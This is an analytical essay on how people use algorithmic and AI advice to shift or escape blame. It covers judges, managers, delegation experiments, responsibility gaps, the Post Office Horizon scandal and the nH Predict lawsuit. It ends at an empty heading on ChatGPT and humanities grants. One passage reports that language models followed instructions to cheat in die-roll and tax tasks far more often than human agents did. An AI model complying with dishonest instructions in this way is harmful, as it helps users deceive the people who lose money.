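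*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Releasing someone against the program's advice probably looked riskier when voters were watching. It is unlikely that judges briefly came to think the program more accurate.

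Aschauer and colleagues tested the same motive in an experiment with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each manager imagined running a business that made walking aids and forecast its sales for the next year. An adviser, described as either a marketing expert or an AI, recommended a figure that the managers could adjust. The recommendation was poor because the researchers had deliberately used an unsuitable forecasting formula. Managers whose final figure missed actual sales by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers were exempt, however large the error, if they left the recommendation unchanged, which let them blame the adviser.

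When the adviser was human, being able to blame the adviser reduced managers' average adjustment from 5.05% to 2.76% and raised their average forecast error from 16.98% to 18.40%. Better forecasts earned slightly more money, so managers gave up both accuracy and pay to avoid explaining themselves. Being able to blame an AI adviser did not have this effect. The average adjustment was 5.18% without the option and 5.99% with it, and the error stayed at about 17%. Managers considered the two advisers equally competent, so a general distrust of algorithms is an unlikely explanation. Managers who felt more comfortable interacting with an AI adjusted its figure less when they could blame it. The researchers treated this comfort as a sign that managers found the AI socially competent.

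The evidence for this difference between human and AI advisers is weak. Only 23 managers had a human adviser they could blame, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). A short written justification is also a mild threat compared with losing a job. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expected their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an AI. Whether superiors would do so depends on how third parties assign blame.

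Algorithmic advice seems to have protected the Kentucky judges from blame, but not the managers. This may be because judges who followed the recommendation could point to elected legislators who had told them how to use the scores, while the managers could blame only the AI. An algorithm may protect decision-makers best when an institution has endorsed its advice.

### What an auditor sees in the files

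Selective adherence matters in a dispute because an official can justify either following an algorithm's advice or ignoring it. If the score supports her view, she cites it. If it does not, she cites her professional judgment, which rules on human review may even require her to use. Either way, the file contains an acceptable reason, even if she based her decision on prejudice.

Suppose three officials each decide 100 benefit claims. Each forms an opinion before looking at the algorithm's score, which matches that opinion in 60 cases. They cite the score only when it matches their decision.

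| Official | Agrees with score from the start | Disagrees, then adopts score | Disagrees and overrules score | Files citing score | Cited scores that match decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100% |
| Follows it selectively | 60 | 8 | 32 | 68 | 100% |
| Always follows it | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The score changed none of the first official's decisions, eight of the second's and 40 of the third's. An auditor who reads only the files that cite a score will still conclude that all three follow the system perfectly. Seeing all 100 scores would correct that impression, because the match between scores and decisions falls to 60% for the first official and 68% for the second. To learn how many of those matches the score caused, the auditor would also need a record of what each official thought before she saw it.

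The files can hide unequal treatment in the same way. Suppose an official is inclined to refuse 20 claims from each of two groups, and the score favours all 40 claimants. She follows the score and approves 15 claims from group A and five from group B, then refuses the rest on her own judgment. Every cited score matches its decision, but she has overruled a favourable score for 15 of the 20 claimants in group B and only five of the 20 in group A. A refused claimant whose letter mentions only professional judgment may never learn that the score favoured him.

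This resembles Nadia showing her friend one favourable reply and hiding the others, except that an organisation's software can record every score. Angelova and colleagues could calculate override rates because the court data included both the recommendation and the decision. They did not know what judges would have decided without advice, but release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain. Defendants just above and below that point are similar, so most of the drop is probably due to the recommendation.

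An official who consults a chatbot on her own phone leaves auditors no record of what it advised or whether she followed it. Even a complete record could mislead them if she tells the chatbot her opinion first, because it will agree with her more often and she will have fewer answers to overrule. Recording her opinion beforehand would help only if the chatbot had no access to it.

### When advice improves decisions

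Overruling an algorithm often makes decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a hypothetical court that released the same share of defendants but chose them by risk score, so that a lenient judge would not look less accurate merely because she released more people. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so judges had similar defendants and released different shares of them, and the researchers used these differences to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

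On average, the judges' discretion raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15% over the average rate. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made override decisions no better than random. The results were similar across racial groups and definitions of misconduct.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in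 which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Conditions in this court favoured the algorithm. The law gave judges the single narrow aim of releasing most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests, and the program's designers had tested it on local defendants. Judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally took less than five minutes. A person with more time and better information might do better than these judges did. In this court, a later arrest or missed court date can show who was right. Many disputes have no such later event, so it is hard to tell whether an official who overruled the advice improved on it.

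Angelova and colleagues review research from other fields with similarly mixed results. Managers who often overruled hiring recommendations hired worse employees, and most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. Giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information.

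Explaining an AI's advice does not reliably help people decide when to follow it. Matschak and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and some also saw which features had influenced its answer. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to feel more strongly that it was responsible, and these were associated with more harmful switches. Helpful switches showed no comparable effect. An official who can cite a detailed explanation may not have checked the advice any more carefully.

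A program that gives the same recommendation to everyone with the same score can make treatment more equal, but only if decision-makers follow it at similar rates. In Virginia, a risk tool recommended some offenders for diversion, but the median judge diverted only about 40% of them. The American Constitution Society estimates that following the tool could have increased diversions by up to 25%, but the actual diversion rate fell from 34% to 33%.

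Requiring everyone to follow the advice would remove this variation, but it would also prevent the best decision-makers from correcting mistakes. A court could leave discretion only to them, but it would have to know who they are. Although Angelova and colleagues had tens of thousands of cases, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

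## Who is blamed after a person relies on an AI

Suppose a letting agent turns down a tenant because a screening program mixed up her records with someone else's and scored her as likely to fall behind on the rent. The agent helped cause the harm, but he may not feel responsible for it, and the tenant may not blame him. Punishment is also separate from blame. The tenant could blame him without being able to punish him, or his employer could cut his bonus to placate her without thinking he was at fault.

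Experiments on AI and responsibility usually measure only one or two of these things: what people do when they can hand a decision to an AI, how responsible they feel, and how they judge or fine somebody else. Two results that seem to conflict may both be right, because relying on an AI can make someone feel less responsible without protecting them from a fine.

### Handing a moral decision to an AI

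In surveys, people tend to object to machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether they still object when the alternative is deciding themselves. In two experiments, 5,639 participants could choose between two real donations themselves or delegate the choice. The default was $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers randomly offered each participant either an AI or another participant as the delegate, and gave no details about how either would choose. People who delegated never learned which charity got the money.

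In the first experiment, whose 800 participants were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Some participants in the second experiment knew no donation would follow. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. A wish to save effort would not explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

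Hüholt and Szech think people delegate to an AI partly to get rid of responsibility. Participants who delegated gave lower ratings of their own responsibility than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was about a quarter of a point larger, on a five-point scale, when the delegate was an AI. People who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate, so this does not show that delegating made them feel less responsible.

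The reasons participants wrote down in the first experiment suggest a different motive. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 68 people who chose the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who chose a person. But 30 people said the AI would make a better decision, and only one said this of a human delegate. Participants had no information to support this belief. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people convince themselves of it because it justifies delegating.

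The second experiment gives this idea some support. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases. The effect is small, but it suggests that someone who defends a decision by saying "the AI knew better" may have come to believe this sincerely because they did not want to choose.

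### Acting selfishly or dishonestly through an AI

An AI may make selfish behaviour easier even when it has no influence on the decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman used a dictator game, in which one person divided $10 and the other had no say. The person dividing it could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the recipient significantly less. The researchers also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of the AI's perceived responsibility from that of social distance.

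Prosocial participants, who would normally give more, were more likely to use the AI, which makes it less plausible that selfish people simply preferred it. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it. A workplace equivalent would be a manager who decides to refuse a request and has a chatbot send the refusal.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on lying for money, with 597 and 801 participants. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75% when they wrote a rule telling a program what to report for each number, and to about 50% when they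 chose example data to train it. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest.

The 15% figure should be interpreted carefully because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. However, the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, so the classification cannot account for the whole drop.

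Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it morally easier to lie when they do not have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "report a six every time" knows exactly what they have ordered, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. Similarly, a manager who tells a system to reduce payouts never has to say which valid claims it should refuse, and can later say that nobody asked it to refuse any.

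Vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the delegate is an AI. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. A second task showed a small difference. Participants had to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%.

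The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. When told to cheat fully, human agents did so roughly 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models did so about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models. An employee can refuse a dishonest instruction and later tell an investigator about it. Delegating to a model that complies avoids the refusal, although Köbis and colleagues point out that it may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

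Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### Punishment when a machine fails

The experiments on donations and cheating measured how people behave when they can use an AI. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real money to test whether others forgive them afterwards. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For some the delegate was another person, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to perform about as well as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4, and specified in advance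 the adjustment for each combination of choice and outcome.

After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received an average of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person made little difference. People received an average of €0.73 after their own failure and €0.83 after their delegate's. "Punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward, because the average adjustment was positive even after a failure.

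This is only weak evidence that a machine shields people better than a human delegate does. One result was significant (p = 0.041) and the other was not, but that does not show that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the type of delegate made no difference. Participants did not seem to expect an advantage from the machine either. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and the difference was not significant.

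Other research gives people less reason to expect leniency. Hüholt and Szech describe a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, who also worked with Feier, in which third parties rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), participants rewarded or penalised an agent who had invested money for them. The result of the investment strongly influenced their judgment, whether the agent had made the decision or left it to an algorithm. Someone who relies on an AI may therefore have to justify doing so only if the result is bad, and they cannot count on the AI as an excuse.

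### People who take more responsibility beside an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people can assign more responsibility for a mistake to a person who worked with an AI than to one who worked with a human colleague. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but did not identify which member was to blame. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee was fully responsible. In some versions, participants imagined that they were the employee.

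| Mistake | Person judged | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (experiment 1) | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial information (experiment 2) | Another employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (experiment 2) | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay (experiment 3) | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (experiment 4) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
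| Discrimination (experiment 4) | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human received between 7 and 14 points more when the partner was an AI, whether the case involved a minor filing error or serious misconduct. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how free to choose each team member seemed. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume the employee had the real discretion. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference between the two kinds of team. In the fourth experiment, there was no sign that the effect depended on how much of a mind participants thought the partner had.

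Autonomy is a plausible explanation, but the researchers measured it rather than changing it, so participants may have first decided who was responsible and then described that person as more autonomous. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments, and every scenario concerned bank loans.

Studies of managers found a similar pattern. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments with more than 400 managers, who considered using sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. They took more responsibility for a possible breach of ethical norms when an algorithm recommended this than when the human resources department did. The difference disappeared when the scenario involved no breach. One possible reason is that managers can tell themselves that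 human resources staff are specialists who must have had a justification, but find it harder to treat an algorithm as someone who shares the blame. That would fit the experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, in which managers gave up accuracy so that they could blame a human adviser, but did not do so for an AI.

A second article from the university, *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, reports on a study by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński of questionable marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendation were blamed more than managers who relied on a human team that used AI tools. They also felt more responsible and were less willing to go ahead. If this finding holds, a manager who wants to avoid blame would do better to cite colleagues who consulted the AI than to cite the AI itself.

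### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared the AI with. Nyilasy and colleagues compared it with a human coworker, so their results do not show that a person who uses an AI gets more blame than a person who acts alone. Someone acting alone might get all 100 points of blame, while the most an employee working with an AI got was 65.6. Using an AI could therefore reduce a person's share of the blame, but by less than working with a coworker would.

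In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant, which was either switched off or gave the driver warnings. When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale if the assistant had been on. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, which most of them regarded as a tool.

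It is less certain that the device's intelligence made the difference. In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers described the same kind of device without calling it an AI. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the device was on. This fall was not significant in their main analysis, but it is not much smaller than the earlier fall of 28 points, and the follow-up had fewer participants. Perhaps people excuse a driver somewhat whenever a device was supposed to help.

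The driver also got less credit when no crash occurred. Having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points, and participants considered the assistant about as responsible for the good outcome as the driver. In this experiment, the AI's help reduced the driver's credit more than it reduced the driver's blame. Feier and colleagues found no such loss of credit, since people who successfully delegated to the algorithm were rewarded at least as much as those who succeeded on their own.

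The results do not divide neatly by whether the AI advised or decided. Longin and colleagues found that a warning lowered the driver's responsibility, even though a person who only receives advice can reject it. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports something similar for advice in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. When a decision seemed racially biased, input from an AI lowered the decision-maker's perceived responsibility about as much as input from a human adviser, even though participants expected the AI to be less accurate. The recruitment managers also received only advice, but they took on more responsibility. None of these experiments compared advice with delegation while keeping the mistake the same, so they do not show how much the distinction matters.

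Another possibility is that people use AI to excuse themselves but not others. Bocian and Dong (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people attributed moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. In the fourth experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned another employee, by 8.5 points when the human worked with an AI and 9.8 points when the human worked with a colleague. People favoured themselves about equally in both kinds of team, so self-interest cannot explain why the AI left the human with more responsibility. It also cannot explain the leniency that Feier and colleagues observed, because the people who judged the failure were the ones who had lost money.

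The difference between real and imagined stakes fits the results better, though not completely. The experiments in which people used an AI to escape a decision or keep more money involved real payments, while the bank and recruitment scenarios were imaginary. In the donation experiment, real consequences made an AI delegate more attractive and a human delegate less attractive. Imaginary scenarios may therefore understate how much people want an AI to decide for them. But AI also reduced responsibility in the experiments on drivers and biased decisions, which used imaginary scenarios.

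Timing may also matter. Participants who delegated a donation were making a choice and had not been accused of anything, whereas in the bank scenarios the audit had already found fault with the team. Someone may choose an AI because it makes a decision feel like less of a burden, and learn only after a complaint that other people still regard the decision as theirs. An experiment could test this by asking the same people how responsible they feel when they make the choice and again after a complaint.

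Perceived autonomy can explain the findings on both sides. If people see an AI as an agent, as many of those who used ChatGPT in the dictator game seem to have done, they can assign it some of the responsibility. If they see it as software that follows a bank's instructions, they hold the human mostly responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might even reverse if the AI had broad authority or the employee had to follow a fixed procedure. Researchers could test this by keeping the mistake the same and varying how autonomous the AI appears.

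If autonomy does matter this much, a person citing an AI can influence who is blamed by choosing how to describe it. A manager could say "the system decided" after a failure, which suggests an independent agent, and "I used a tool" after a success, which suggests that the manager was in charge, even though the system works the same way in both cases.

### The responsibility gap

All these experiments measure whom people hold responsible. Philosophers also ask whom it would be fair to hold responsible, and the answer may be nobody. This worry goes back to *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Matthias. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does, but a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither can predict, even in principle. Matthias argues that they therefore cannot be held responsible. In his view, society must either stop using such machines,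 which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Even if an AI system's behavior is unpredictable, people may still be responsible for the harm it causes. A drug company cannot predict which patient will react badly to a medicine, but it can still be at fault for skipping a trial. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) makes this point about AI by comparing it with pharmaceuticals and aviation. Investigators in those fields can rarely trace every cause of a harm, yet they can assign responsibility for decisions people made during design, deployment and oversight.

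In the example of the tenant, the developer could have known that such programs sometimes confuse one person's records with another's, even if nobody could have predicted that it would happen to her. The letting agency could have let applicants see and correct their records, and the agent could have asked her about the debt before refusing. A gap in responsibility remains only if everyone took reasonable care and the mistake happened anyway. The agency can still owe her an explanation and a new decision in that case, because neither depends on anyone deserving blame.

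It can be dangerous when people want to punish someone but have no suitable target. Feier and colleagues call this the retribution gap, a term from the philosopher John Danaher. In their example, after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

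A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research, this can happen accidentally or intentionally. The newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

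Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same case. Matthias argues that there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame, while Elish predicts that people will blame whoever was closest. A survey cannot refute Matthias's claim about fairness. But if people generally reasoned as he does, they would blame humans less as a system became harder to predict. On Elish's account, people would still blame the employee, even if the organisation that chose the system had far more control over what happened.

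The experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues were not designed to show a moral crumple zone, although their results look like evidence for one. The scenarios did not specify how much control the employee had, so participants may have reasonably assumed that a human could overrule the AI. Participants also could not blame the bank's management or the company that built the system, because the scale ran only from the employee to the partner. Because the two shares always added up to 100, they could not answer that nobody was responsible, which is what a responsibility gap would look like.

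A better experiment would vary the circumstances of the same harmful refusal. In one version, the employee has an hour to check each file and can freely overrule the system. In another, she has ten seconds and needs a supervisor's permission to disagree. Participants would separately rate how much blame the employee, the employer, the developer and the AI deserve, and could give all of them a low rating. If participants blamed the employee about as much in both versions, that would support Elish's account. If they blamed all the humans less when the system was less predictable, they would be reasoning as Matthias does.

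The difference in control also matters when someone uses an AI as an excuse. Musk chose to ask ChatGPT about himself and Altman, so nobody could say that he was under the system's control. An employee who says "the system wouldn't let me do otherwise" may be making an excuse or describing her job accurately. Killoran and Park treat such complaints as a sign that an organisation may have moved too much authority from its staff to the software. An investigator can check the employee's claim by finding out whether she could overrule the system, how long she had for each case and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with it.

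## Organisations that cite a system against the people it affects

An organisation that cites a computer's output against a customer, patient or grant-holder usually controls both the system and the records about it. Three court cases show how this can work. The British Post Office used accounting software to recover money from the people who ran its branches. The American insurer UnitedHealth allegedly used predictions of recovery time to stop paying for patients' care. US government staff used ChatGPT to label humanities grants before cancelling them.

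### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office's use of Horizon, software built by Fujitsu, is the most fully documented case of an organisation using computer output to defeat people who dispute it, although Horizon was not AI. From 1999 Horizon recorded transactions in branches run by subpostmasters, most of whom were self-employed. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and entered the totals. Horizon compared these with the totals it had calculated from the recorded transactions. If the branch held less, the difference was a shortfall.

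A shortfall can mean that somebody stole money, that somebody made a mistake at the counter or that Horizon's figure was wrong. The software could not show which had happened, but the Post Office generally treated the amount as a debt. From 2005, subpostmasters could choose on screen to pay the shortfall or "settle centrally", which moved it to an account, and the Post Office then pursued them for it. The screen had no option for disputing the figure, so they had to ring a helpline. Some signed accounts showing money they did not have, because otherwise they could not open the next day, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting.

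Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Because Castleton's agreement with the Post Office made him its agent, the judge treated the accounts he had signed as his own and expected him to prove them wrong. This in effect turned Horizon's figures into his admission, although he had been disputing them all along. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

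### What the Post Office knew about Horizon's errors

In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug in Horizon that made some branches' accounts disagree with the Post Office's central records. According to notes of the meeting, which later became evidence in the High Court (2019), wide knowledge of the bug could make branches lose confidence in Horizon and could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its data. One proposed solution was for Fujitsu to change the branches' figures, and the notes record a moral problem with doing so without telling the branches. In the same year a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

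That bug comes first in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), which is attached to the judgment and lists Horizon's faults and the years in which they occurred. Another bug shows how an honest person could end up owing money. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Its records then showed the branch holding an extra £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu traced 112 occurrences of the problem in 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of them at the time, which helped the Post Office argue that its checks caught errors, but the bug had gone unnoticed for years.

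### How the Post Office defended Horizon in court

A group of 555 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office, which maintained that its Horizon software was robust and very unlikely to have caused their losses. For years the Post Office had also denied that anyone could alter a branch's transactions remotely, but the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

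The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, calculated that bugs would affect very few of the millions of monthly accounts that branches had produced. The judge rejected his calculations because they rested on unsound assumptions. Even a correct figure would not have shown that the subpostmasters were to blame. Suppose a bug creates a large shortfall in one monthly account out of 10,000, and theft does so equally often. Both are rare, but they are equally likely to have caused any particular large shortfall. The probability that a bug caused a shortfall depends on how common bugs are compared with the other explanations, and on what is known about the particular branch.

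The judge found that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was not remotely robust. Its replacement was somewhat better but still did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. Only the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, concluded that parties should advance a realistic case with carefully considered evidence. Green had represented the subpostmasters.

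The parties had settled just before the judgment. In 2021 the Court of Appeal began to quash convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. According to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people have received more than £1.2 billion in compensation.

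The public inquiry has so far published one volume of its report. It covers compensation and the effects on victims, and includes 17 first-hand accounts, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that some employees, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. This leaves open which of them actually knew.

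Five more volumes will trace the events in order. In July, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the volumes were still some months from completion, partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond. The police are waiting for the final report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

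### nH Predict and the end of nursing care

UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that the US government pays for as an alternative to its own Medicare programme for older and disabled people. The plans cover a limited period in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after a hospital stay. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need this care and the date they would be discharged. The program compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of earlier patients.

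The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying 19 days after he began physical therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died in July 2023. His estate and other patients' representatives sued that November.

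Patients received a notice that their cover would end on a certain date. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth got these dates from nH Predict, pressed its staff to keep patients' stays close to the estimates, and disciplined those who did not. They also say that when patients and doctors asked for nH Predict's reports, staff refused, saying the reports were proprietary. If this is true, patients could argue about their health but had no way to challenge the prediction itself.

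UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which it said follow the government's coverage criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It called the program a guide that helps it tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can officially call an estimate a guide while its managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. The dispute is over whether UnitedHealth's managers judged staff this way.

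### What the alleged error rate shows

The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that nH Predict is highly inaccurate. But they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and more than 18 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 denials. The reversals alone are therefore compatible with almost any overall error rate.

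Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the appealed denials would be wrong more often than the rest. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, and their denials could include some of the worst mistakes. If UnitedHealth reversed nine out of ten of the denials it reconsidered, it could not safely assume that the others were right, so it seems to have had a reason to investigate.

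A reversal also does not prove that nH Predict made a bad estimate. The program estimates how long similar patients usually stayed, which does not determine whether this patient still qualifies for care. If it correctly gives 17 days as the median stay for patients like Lokken, about half of them stayed longer, so an insurer that used 17 days as a limit would cut off many patients too early. The records behind the estimate may also include patients who left because their insurer stopped paying, in which case the estimate would partly reflect past refusals rather than medical need.

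### The latest rulings on nH Predict

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let some of the claims proceed (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). He held that federal Medicare law blocked several state-law claims. The surviving claims concern breaches of the plan's own terms (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). In July 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a separate lawsuit about how UnitedHealth markets its plans, on the ground that federal law blocked the entire case (Hilton, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*, 2026).

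The restriction to plan terms makes the company's description of nH Predict central to the case. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that nH Predict is inaccurate. UnitedHealth may have broken its promise if the program effectively made the decisions, even when they were medically right. If clinicians decided, a poor estimate would not by itself breach that promise. UnitedHealth therefore has a strong legal reason to call the program a guide, though the description may still be true.

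The plaintiffs asked for internal documents that could show which account is right. UnitedHealth opposed the request in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360 reported that the documents include records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment.

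That summer UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing to challenge prices that a regulator has accepted. It said it had not understood the plaintiffs' theory of damages well enough to raise the defence earlier. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline had passed more than a year before. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins nevertheless allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days after the ruling. None of these rulings decides whether nH Predict determined anyone's cover.

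### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

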